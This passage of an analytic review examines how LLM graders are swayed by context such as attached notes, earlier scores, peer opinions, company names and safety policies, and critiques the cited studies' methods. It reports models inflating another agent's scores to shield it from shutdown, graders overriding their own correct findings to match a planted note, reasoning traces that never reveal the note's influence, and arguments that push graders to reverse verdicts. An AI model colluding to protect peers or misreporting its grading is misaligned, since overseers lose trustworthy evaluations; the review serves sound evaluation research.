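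Some evidence suggests that newer models also respond to consequences. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that recent models sometimes protect another AI agent from shutdown, in some scenarios by inflating its scores. The replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference when a human employee faced dismissal instead. These experiments also told the grader how well it had worked with the agent or employee before, so they do not isolate the effect of the consequence.

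### Reasoning traces that never mention the note

Because DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning, Gupta and colleagues could check whether that reasoning referred to the notes. They used a program to search the reasoning for 4,560 judgments, one for each reply under each note, for words and phrases linked to the consequences, and found none. They conclude that the notes change verdicts in a way that inspecting the reasoning cannot detect.

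An exact zero is surprising because the search terms include ordinary words such as "production", "consequence" and "permanently". Many of the replies are about harmful activities, including mixing dangerous chemicals. In thousands of traces about such material, a model would probably write "production" or "consequence" now and then for reasons unrelated to the note. A likely explanation is that the program searched empty or incomplete traces, for instance because the online service returned the reasoning separately from the answer, though nothing in the paper confirms this. The researchers could test it by reporting how long the traces were and how often the same words occurred under the neutral prompt.

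Some of this grader's data seems to be missing. The detailed tables account for only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments, although the paper reports extracting a verdict from every one. Most of the missing judgments are from MT-bench, where each result is based on 9 to 13 of the 80 replies and two of the four kinds of reply do not appear.

Even with complete traces, a count of zero would mean only that the model never used the listed terms. The search would have missed a remark about "this safety audit". A trace that doesn't mention the note also doesn't prove that the note had a hidden influence on that verdict. Many verdicts were the same with and without the note, and in those cases there may have been no influence to mention.

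The experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues on date and source labels is better evidence that graders can leave an influence out of their explanations. But it examined reasons given alongside a choice, which may differ from the reasoning a model writes before it decides.

Influence can also be visible in the record of a grader's work. The graders in the study by Brown and colleagues could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. For each item, the researchers took the majority verdict of three runs without a note and of three runs with a note that asserted the opposite verdict. Another language model then compared the records for items where a correct verdict had become wrong. In 67% of these cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the grader investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note.

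In one example, a grader confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but failed the work because an expert had supposedly failed it. Anyone reading that record could see the problem. But grading reports ordinarily cite expert opinions and not threatened shutdowns, so the influence of consequences might still be visible less often. Operators can check for it without relying on the reports by grading a sample of items with and without the note and comparing the verdicts.

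### Resources, urgency and other organisational circumstances

An organisation's circumstances are harder to dismiss than a threatened shutdown, because they often affect what it ought to do. A plan that is sensible for a company with money to spare may be reckless for one about to run out. A written policy can also make circumstances part of the standard.

*When Algorithms Meet Ethics*, a preregistered preprint from February 2026, studied how such circumstances affect recommendations rather than grades. It used three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 5,000 short descriptions of ethical decisions at work. The descriptions varied in resource scarcity, urgency, the power of the people affected, the severity of the outcome, procedural fairness and transparency requirements. The researchers analysed 14,306 replies after excluding 694 that had no clear recommendation.

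Scarce resources raised the chance that a model would endorse the proposed action by 12.0 percentage points. Severe outcomes lowered it by 11.3 points, and an emphasis on fair procedure lowered it by 10.1. The abstract does not single out an effect of urgency or stakeholder power. When several circumstances were ethically unfavourable, the estimated shift from the baseline was about 27 points.

These effects are substantial, but many may be reasonable. Severe harm is a good reason to oppose an action, and scarcity can make an unattractive option the best one available. The design changed the situation itself, so it cannot show how a grader would score one fixed text. In the preprint, 24 experts also compared pairs of responses and judged 58.7% of the differences they detected to be problematic for an advisory system. Their judgments are stronger evidence of a fault than the shifts alone.

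The comparison with human framing effects is less persuasive. The preprint compares its results to a 22-percentage-point effect that it attributes to Tversky and Kahneman, and finds them similar. In their disease problem, though, 22% was the result for one of the two descriptions, and the results for the two descriptions differed by 50 percentage points.

The models' justifications changed along with their recommendations. Appeals to overall benefit were 6.7 points more common when resources were scarce, and appeals to duty were 2.4 points more common when the stakes were high. The preprint calls this "adaptive rationalization", meaning that the models pick whichever ethical theory supports a conclusion suited to the context. They may instead have been discussing whichever consideration each case made prominent, as a human adviser would. An experimenter could test these two explanations by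 stating the ethical principle in advance and seeing whether the models still departed from it.

In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) found that assigning models an organisational culture also substantially changed their answers to fixed questionnaires on business ethics and green supply chains. In some conditions, the models answered as an employee of an organisation with one of four cultures, including an achievement-driven "market" culture and a "hierarchy" culture built on structure and control. But a model told to answer as someone from a competitive firm is supposed to give different answers, so the change may show only that it followed the instruction. A company that describes its culture in its ordinary system prompt, however, may not intend that description to affect how the model rates suppliers.

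Assigned roles have a comparable effect on readings of financial documents. In *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 read 3,575 company filings in nine roles, including a long-only investor, who can only buy shares, and a short seller, who profits when they fall. The average gap between the most and least favourable role for the same filing ranged from 0.52 in utilities to 0.66 in real estate, on a score that is below zero for pessimistic readings. Random variation between runs would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of nine scores even if the roles had no effect. Because each sector has its own filings, the experiment does not show how the score would change if a prompt assigned the same filing to a different sector. As with the investor and activist roles that Camuffo and colleagues assigned, a short seller is supposed to look for weaknesses, so an operator who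 wants a neutral reading should not assign that role.

### The same text from different companies

Very few experiments keep the graded text fixed and change only the stated size, sector or mission of an organisation. The closest ones come from finance and mostly vary the company's name, which also changes the implied size, sector and reputation.

Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, took roughly 10,000 descriptions of results by companies listed in Tokyo. Seven models rated the sentiment of each text from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with a prompt that named the company and once with a prompt that did not. Qwen2-7B gave usable pairs of scores for fewer than a fifth of the texts. The counts for the other six work out as follows:

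| Grader | Same score (%) | Higher with name (%) | Lower with name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88.5 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.7 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.2 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.7 | 3.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.4 | 15.7 | 16.9 |

Most scores stayed the same, and nearly all the others changed by one point. Without repeat runs, we cannot tell how many of those changes were noise. Noise might well explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's almost equal numbers of rises and falls, but it is a poor explanation for Claude 3 Haiku, which lowered more than five times as many scores as it raised.

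The test may also understate the influence of a company's identity, because the texts themselves can reveal it. The paper's sample text, from Nissan, names the company in its second sentence, so the grader can identify it in both conditions. Naming Nissan in the prompt then adds little information.

The models did not consistently favour large companies. Companies whose scores rose were on average larger than those whose scores fell with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, but smaller with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper describes the GPT-3.5 result as a bias against small companies, but its figures indicate a bias in their favour.

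Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, examined size and sector more directly. Six models decided whether to buy or sell each of 427 large American stocks after reading equal numbers of arguments for the two sides. Every argument predicted a price change of 5%, up or down, and each model made ten decisions per stock. The researchers summarised them as

preference score = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10

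DeepSeek-V3's average score fell from 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies to 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1's average barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.40, and its scores did not differ significantly between sectors either. Scores from Mistral's model did not differ significantly by company size or sector, while scores from the other four models differed significantly by both.

The paper interprets the pattern as a preference for large companies. However, the formula discards the sign, so ten decisions to sell give the same score of 1 as ten decisions to buy. The results show that DeepSeek-V3 was more one-sided about large companies, not that it rated them more favourably. GPT-4.1's score was nearly constant, but it could still have switched from buying large companies to selling small ones. A model that tossed a coin would average about 0.25 on this measure, so some of GPT-4.1's apparent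 preference is probably chance. The evidence was balanced, but the arguments also differed from stock to stock.

The company's name, like an author's university, should affect only some scores. It is irrelevant to a paragraph's tone but can matter when judging the results the paragraph reports, since sales growth of 4% may be respectable for an established car maker and alarming for a start-up. Nakagawa and colleagues asked for sentiment on a scale from bad to good, which could be read as asking about either the tone or the results.

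An operator who wants to hide the company may have to remove more than its name. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) tested this on transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors. After a standard program masked names and similar details, GPT-4o mini still identified 66.88% of the companies. When a language model did the masking in repeated passes, the share fell to 9.04%. Thorough masking can also remove facts that the grader needs, such as the products whose sales it is assessing.

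A more direct test would attach invented organisations to the same texts and vary one characteristic at a time. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), which examines how models score candidates against an employer's brief, uses a regression that would suit such a test. With one required skill and one characteristic of the employer, it reduces to

score = *α* + *β* · skill + *η* · large + *λ* · (skill × large) + error

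where "skill" is 1 if the candidate has the required skill and "large" is 1 if the employer is a large firm. The coefficient *η* is the amount that a large employer adds to or subtracts from every candidate's score, while *λ* is the extra weight that the skill carries at a large firm. Unless the brief says that large firms need stronger candidates, a grader has little reason to mark everyone down because the employer is large. A change in *λ* is easier to defend, since a small firm may need someone who can cover several jobs and care less about any one skill.

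## Showing earlier scores and other opinions

An earlier score is someone's judgment of the item itself, so it is more direct evidence of quality than a company's name, which is at most a hint. Later graders can easily see such scores. For example, a pipeline may send back a revised answer with its old score attached, or several graders may read one another's opinions before they decide.

Numbers that people have just seen can pull their estimates, even when the numbers are irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Researchers have also found anchoring in courtroom sentencing, negotiations and property valuation, and it persists among experts and among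 people with an incentive to be accurate. Unlike the number on the wheel, an earlier score usually carries some information, so following it may not be a mistake.

### A low score from an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight graders for anchoring. They used 20 fixed answers, five each from summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, which GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. The graders scored each answer from 0 to 5 in three conditions. The first prompt had no metadata, the second called the answer a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and a prior score. They drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under the pass mark of 4.0. With 100 calls per prompt at each of four temperatures, they obtained 185,271 usable scores from 192,000 attempted calls.

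The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Grader | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
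| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven graders scored reliably lower when the prompt included the prior score, based on intervals from resampling by text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop but also by far the widest interval, because its drop varied greatly between texts. Across all graders, the average drop was about 0.3 points for creative writing, factual questions and summaries, but only 0.05 for code review. This may be because faults in code are easier to check, so an earlier score influences graders less.

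The experiment used only low prior scores, so it can't show whether a high one would raise a grader's score, as the 65 on the wheel raised people's estimates. We also can't attribute the drop to the prior score alone, because the third prompt added an attempt number. A grader might mark down a fourth attempt simply because the first three had failed.

A second test used 441 messages from a real compliance system, each labelled by humans as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these (21.62%) when it regraded them without seeing the old label, but only 25 (11.26%) when the prompt included the wrong label. The revision note alone made almost no difference. For the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers presented a wrong label as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.26%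 to 68.49%, and 17 of its 167 correct verdicts changed to the wrong label it had been shown.

### Is it irrational to follow an earlier score?

The prior scores in the main experiment were random, but nothing in the prompt told the graders so. Suppose a grader's own reading of an answer suggests a 4, and the prompt reports that an earlier grader gave it a 2. If the two graders' errors are independent, and no score was much more likely than another beforehand, the most accurate estimate is

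estimate = *w* · (own reading) + (1 − *w*) · (earlier score), where *w* = *σ*<sub>earlier</sub><sup>2</sup> / (*σ*<sub>own</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>earlier</sub><sup>2</sup>)

The two *σ* terms are the typical sizes of the graders' errors. The formula has the same form as the one for author prestige, with the earlier score in place of the university's average. If the two graders are equally reliable, *w* is one half and the estimate is 3. If the earlier grader's errors are typically twice as large, *w* is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.6. A number from a wheel of fortune should get no weight, so the estimate would stay at 4.

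Giving a lower score after seeing a bad earlier mark can therefore be statistically sound. But in this experiment the earlier mark deserved less than equal weight, because the prompt called the answer a revision. The mark presumably belonged to a previous draft, whose faults the writer may have since fixed.

A grader that averages in this way should also respond to the size of the earlier score. With equal weights, an earlier score of 1.0 would turn a 4 into a 2.5, while a 3.9 would barely change it. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, using earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. The probability that the score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%. The size of the earlier score hardly mattered, which the researchers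 call a threshold-like response to the presence of a failing score.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks, because these probabilities cover only the first digit. If GPT-4.1 had given the prior score a quarter of the weight, its scores would have ranged from 4.0 after a prior score of 1.0 to 4.7 after a prior score of 3.9. All would begin with a 4, and their average would be 4.37, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Reporting the average score for each prior score would show whether there is a threshold.

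They did report how the full score responded on another text, a summary about relativity. There the size of the prior score did matter, and each extra point raised GPT-4.1's own score by 0.27. Its average score was 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 with it, close to the 3.77 predicted by giving the prior score a weight of 0.27. So both texts fit a grader that gives the prior score about a quarter of the weight. That weight would be right if prior scores had errors about 1.7 times as large as the grader's own, which is a reasonable guess about marks for a previous draft. But these results cover only two texts and one model.

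The compliance data are another reason not to call the behaviour irrational. Across both groups of messages, GPT-4.1 labelled 48.8% correctly without seeing an earlier label, and the old classifier 49.7%, so there was no good reason to prefer GPT-4.1's label to the classifier's. But every earlier label shown in the experiment was wrong, whereas in ordinary use about half would have been right. The results therefore measure how much accuracy GPT-4.1 loses by following wrong labels and don't measure how much it might gain from correct ones.

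Sensible updating should give more weight to more reliable sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that models do this when answering questions, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. If the user backed one wrong option and a more credible source backed another, models that changed their answers mostly followed the source. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models agree mainly to win the user's approval.

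None of this shows that the updates are the right size. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to check, which is to record the probability a model assigns to a claim before and after new evidence, then compare the second probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the first. The same comparison would work for graders if the prompt stated how accurate the earlier grader had been.

### Why an operator may still want independent scores

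Even a grader that made perfect use of an earlier score could distort the final result. Suppose an operator plans to average two equally reliable graders whose own readings are 2 and 4. If neither sees the other's score, the average is 3. If the second grader sees the 2, it reports its best estimate, 3, and the average falls to 2.5. The first reading now has three quarters of the weight, because it counts both directly and through the second grader's score.

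The average is also less accurate when the second grader has seen the first score. Its error is typically 0.79 times that of a single grader, compared with 0.71 times when the scores are independent. A two-point disagreement that might have led someone to check the answer has also shrunk to one point. The second grader gave its best estimate, but the operator needed a score made without seeing the first one.

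Independence is scarce even among graders that never see one another's verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *k* graders whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

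On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, *φ* was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if the graders were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single grader 71.8%. The compliance data show the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label to 65.77% of the messages that the old classifier had mislabelled, without having seen that label.

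Shared errors also affect how far a grader should follow an earlier score, because the formula assumed independent errors. If two graders tend to make the same mistakes, an earlier score that agrees with the grader's own reading is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Opinions from peers and majorities

Discussion among AI agents can change both their final answer and how a grader scores it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separates these two effects. Four small open-weight models answered 500 questions from each of three collections, read the opinions of six invented people, and answered again. For TruthfulQA, the collection about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated the probability that each answer supported a particular wrong claim. This probability averaged 14.2% when the models answered again without reading any opinions, 32.6% after six wrong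 opinions and 9.0% after six correct ones. Wrong opinions raised the average more than correct ones lowered it, though it could have fallen by at most 14.2 percentage points.

The four models and two from OpenAI then graded the second answers from 1 to 5, both with and without the peers' opinions in the prompt. Since each answer was the same both times, any systematic difference came from the grader. Guerra and colleagues model the rating that grader *j* tends to give answer *i* as

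*α*<sub>*j*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *β*<sub>*j*</sub>) + *γ*<sub>*j*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *θ* is the quality of the answer, *β* is the grader's severity and *α* is how well the grader separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the grader sees the peers, and *d* is 1 if they are all correct, −1 if they are all wrong and 0 if they are split. A positive *γ* means that a grader's ratings rise when the peers are all correct and fall when they are all wrong.

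The graders moved in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, *γ* was +0.64 for Mistral 7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5 7B, and negative for Gemma 2 9B (−0.33), Llama 3.1 8B (−0.24), GPT-5.4-mini (−0.17) and GPT-4o (−0.10). A researcher who let the grader read the discussion would overestimate the harm from wrong peers with Mistral and underestimate it with Gemma. Averaging the graders could hide the problem without solving it. The direction isn't always fixed for a given model either, because Qwen had clearly positive values on the other two collections.

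Negative values could arise in at least two ways. A correct answer may look better next to six wrong ones, or the grader may have treated the wrong peer answers as correct and rewarded answers that agreed with them. The model can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't account for whether the graded answer agrees with the peers. Splitting the results by agreement would show which graders rewarded answers for matching the peers.

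Guerra and colleagues also tested whether the four open-weight graders could recognise a correct answer. The graders gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time without a reference answer, but 97.5% of the time with one in the prompt. The reference also widened the average gap between scores for correct and wrong answers from 1.59 points to 3.30. Graders this unreliable without a reference have some reason to use other people's opinions, which is another argument against treating every shift as a bias. Their blind ratings are also a poor measure of correctness.

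Recent graders are less swayed by a simple appeal to popularity than older ones were. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked graders which of two answers was better and added a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse one. Five models from 2026 (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and the 5.5 versions of Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet) changed 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond repeat noise, compared with 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 often overrode their own correct findings to match a conclusion attributed to an expert.

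The improvement can also disappear when a company adapts a model for grading. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. The claimed majority changed 26 and 27 in 100 of their verdicts, compared with 6 in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. The difference could come from the extra training, the request format or the lack of a written explanation. All eight models reacted more strongly to a majority of 90% than to one of 60%, as they should if they treat the claim as evidence.

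### Grading many items in one conversation

A grader can also see its own earlier verdicts when operators send many items through a single conversation, which they often do because it is cheaper. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect on 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. The models judged each item alone and again after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, 90% of which had ended in the same answer.

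On average, the history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points towards the earlier verdicts. The effect was more than twice as large for items on which a model's verdict already varied between runs. A history of mostly "no" had about one and a half times as much effect as a history of mostly "yes". The overall effect is small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and would shrink to about 0.03 on the least favourable assumption about the roughly 7% of replies that could not be parsed.

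A run of rejections might be legitimate evidence that a batch is poor, and it makes sense for that evidence to matter most in doubtful cases. But the models shifted by the same amount after five verdicts as after 50, even though 50 are much better evidence about the batch. In many uses, such as grading student essays, the rest of the batch should not affect the verdict anyway.

In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in a graduate software engineering course, where students had written reports on research papers. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 of these reports separately, then in one continuous conversation in alphabetical order by filename, and then in another in reverse order. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the scores. Grades in both continuous conversations differed significantly from the separate grades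 (*p* < 0.001), but they did not differ significantly between the two orders (*p* = 0.151).

The history also changed how the reports ranked. The intraclass correlation with the separate grades was 0.374 for alphabetical order and 0.511 for reverse order. Two runs of the same model on the full set of 180 reports had agreed at 0.67 or better, so random variation between runs probably explains only part of the change. The history contained the earlier reports and feedback as well as the grades, so a long and distracting prompt may also have lowered the agreement.

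Separate grading also looked better at finding weak work. Of the reports that human markers had given a B or lower, 41.67% were in the bottom fifth of the separate grades, compared with 33.33% and 25.00% in the continuous conversations. These percentages fit a group of only 12 weak reports, of which the model found five, four and three, so this is slight evidence. Zhou and colleagues recommend a fresh conversation for each batch, but a batch can contain many reports, so Temkit's advice to start one for every item is safer. If that costs too much, Temkit suggests mixing items that will probably pass with items that will probably fail.

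### Challenges after the verdict

Another opinion may arrive only after the grader has decided, as when a student disputes a mark. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, answer multiple-choice questions and then showed them a conflicting answer from another model. The models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came from a user as a follow-up than when they compared both answers side by side in one prompt. Challenges with detailed reasoning were more persuasive, even when the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. Casual objections also swayed the models more readily than formal critiques, even when the casual objections offered little or no justification.

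A user who bothers to object may have noticed a real mistake, so it is defensible for a grader to be somewhat more willing to reconsider. But a casual remark without reasons contains less evidence than a full critique, so the grader should not give it more weight.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would keep their verdict on which of two answers was better. Both graders almost always did when the researchers reran the same prompt or neutrally asked them to reconsider. They reversed their verdict much more often when someone argued for the other answer, especially by claiming that experts disagreed. A test that only reran the prompt would have made both graders look dependable.

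As a control, the researchers in the same study also chose which answer to argue for without regard to the first verdict. The graders still changed their verdicts, but they did not shift overall towards the answer being argued for. The challenges seem to have made the verdicts less stable without giving the challenger reliable control over them. For an appeal, it may therefore be better to open a new conversation and present the original assessment and the objection side by side, as in the comparison where Kim and Khashabi's models accepted the objection less often.

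### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader to ignore what it has seen. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried warning it that prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes must not influence its judgment. As an alternative, they told it to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. They tested both instructions with GPT-4.1 on the relativity summary and the compliance messages. The accuracy figures below combine the two groups of messages, and every label in the last column is wrong.

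| Prompt | Summary: no metadata → prior score | Messages correct: no label → wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 → 3.82 | 48.8% → 39.7% |
| Step by step | 4.46 → 3.83 | 52.4% → 42.4% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 51.9% → 48.3% |

On the messages, the warning cut the loss of accuracy from about nine points to less than four. On the summary, it did not reduce the drop in score, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. But the size of the prior score no longer mattered, and GPT-4.1 took off about the same amount after a prior score of 1.0 as after a 3.9. This is better evidence of a threshold than the first-digit probabilities were, because no weighted average would produce it. The warning may have drawn attention to the answer's earlier failure, even though it ruled out using the number.

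Whether the warning failed on the summary depends on the comparison. The warning raised the score from 4.25 to 4.50 even when there was no metadata to ignore. With metadata present, the warned grader scored only 0.20 points below the ordinary prompt without metadata, and its average stayed above the pass mark. We can't tell which comparison is right because the test had no human score to show what the summary deserved.

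Step-by-step reasoning did not protect GPT-4.1. It increased the drop on the summary to 0.63 points, and accuracy on the messages fell about as much as with the ordinary prompt. Models trained to reason at length have given mixed results elsewhere. They showed only mild anchoring in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). But in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 became much less accurate when the prompt claimed that most people preferred a wrong answer. Its reasoning typically began with an independent assessment, then considered the supposed consensus and revised the assessment to match.

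Instructions to resist outside opinions can also make a model ignore good ones. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% versus 78% of the time), which seems to favour Opus, but it also adopted suggestions from a credible source less often (27% versus 98%). Half of the suggestions corrected answers that the model had got wrong. System prompts written to reduce deference to users also reduced the use of reliable sources.

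An operator who wants an independent verdict can avoid this trade-off by removing the earlier score from the prompt. If the other opinions might be useful, Guerra and colleagues suggest having the grader score the item blind first, then score it again after seeing the discussion. The operator can use the blind score in any average and look into cases where the second score is very different.

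## Supplying information or standards that should change the score

Removing an earlier score keeps a grader from using information that it should ignore. But operators also add context to change the score, for example by explaining a slang term or supplying a new safety policy or a university's marking criteria. A grader that keeps its old verdict in such a case will look reliable in a test of invariance, even though it has ignored information that it should have used.

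### Flip rates and trained priors

Alloula and colleagues measured how 13 safety graders responded to this kind of context. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three were models that developers had trained to classify safety: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Write *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x* | *s*) for the verdict of grader *j* on request *x* under policy *s*, and let *c* be an explanation of something in the request. Over *N* requests,

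context-sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ **1**{*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> with *c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *s*) ≠ *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *s*)}

steerability = (1/*N*) Σ **1**{*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *s*′) ≠ *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *s*)}

Here *s*′ is the changed policy, and **1**{…} equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree, so both measures are flip rates.

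Alloula and colleagues explain why new context might not change a verdict by supposing that training leaves a grader with two prior beliefs. One is about what words mean, which affects how the grader interprets a request, and the other is about which kinds of content count as unsafe, which affects how it applies the policy. The verdict changes only if the new context outweighs the relevant prior.

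Suppose training has left a grader with odds of 99 to 1 that a certain kind of request is unsafe, and a sentence in the policy counts as evidence of 20 to 1 that it is safe. The combined odds are 99 to 20 that the request is unsafe, so the grader still answers "unsafe". A grader with no prior opinion would follow the same sentence and answer "safe" at 20 to 1. These numbers are invented, since Alloula and colleagues did not measure the priors directly, but two testable predictions follow from this reasoning. Explanations should matter most when the words are unfamiliar, and graders should follow a policy most readily when it doesn't conflict with what they learned in training.

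### Explaining unfamiliar words

To test the first prediction, annotators wrote 194 English requests, called NovelPrompts, that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, close to the end of many of the models' training data. They also wrote a short explanation of each new term. Adding these explanations raised the graders' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a grader catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With explanations, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command A became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

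Explanations did not consistently help on a second set, MultilingualPrompts, which has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. About half of these requests depended on local knowledge, but most of the graders probably already had it. The graders changed their verdicts about twice as often on the new English terms as on these requests, and in both sets they did so more often when a request contained rarer words. This fits the idea of a prior, although word frequency in a large sample of web text is only a rough guide to a particular model's knowledge.

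When Alloula and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each request came with the wrong one, F1 barely changed, though good and bad changes of verdict may have cancelled out. The graders that changed most after relevant explanations also tended to change most after irrelevant ones, and Nemotron Safety Guard was the most sensitive in every comparison. The formula's measure of context-sensitivity therefore includes some reaction to extra text, as well as repeat noise. Subtracting the flip rate for irrelevant explanations would give a better estimate of how much graders use the explanations' content.

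A low flip rate can also be correct. One request asked why people online kept writing "learn Chinese" and whether everyone would soon speak the language. The phrase is a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, who may end up playing in China. No grader changed its verdict when given this information, and the question seems harmless with either meaning.

### Changing the safety policy

Graders adapted much less well to new policies. The base policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It labelled only high-severity content unsafe, so neutral information was usually safe. Policy A made all content about self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. Policy B made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm.

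On MultilingualPrompts, the graders changed an average of 5% of their verdicts under the new policies, but more than 15% should have changed according to the human labels. Even if every change was right, the graders missed about two thirds of the necessary changes.

This comparison somewhat overstates the failure, because it assumes the grader was right to begin with. A grader that had wrongly labelled the question about self-harm support as unsafe under the base policy would be right under policy B without changing its label. Measuring accuracy under the new policy avoids this problem. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on safe and unsafe items, so giving everything the same label scores 50%. In each cell, the first figure is for the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and the second is for the labels "1" and "2".

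| Material graded | Base policy (%) | Policy A (%) | Policy B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2 → 68.1 | 57.5 → 68.1 | 54.1 → 55.9 |
| Multilingual requests with replies | 72.6 → 70.8 | 68.9 → 69.3 | 68.4 → 49.4 |
| Requests with new terms | 66.4 → 67.5 | 62.5 → 64.3 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| Requests with new terms, with replies | 65.7 → 63.8 | 66.8 → 69.0 | 62.1 → 69.4 |
| SORRY-Bench replies | 78.2 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 82.7 | 73.2 → 76.9 |

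SORRY-Bench is a public collection of potentially unsafe requests with chatbot replies. Its versions of policies A and B redefine different subjects. With the ordinary labels, accuracy was lower under the new policy than under the base policy in eight of ten comparisons. The largest fall was to 54.1%, on multilingual requests under policy B. This result is the least certain because it had a standard deviation of 9 points across repeated runs.

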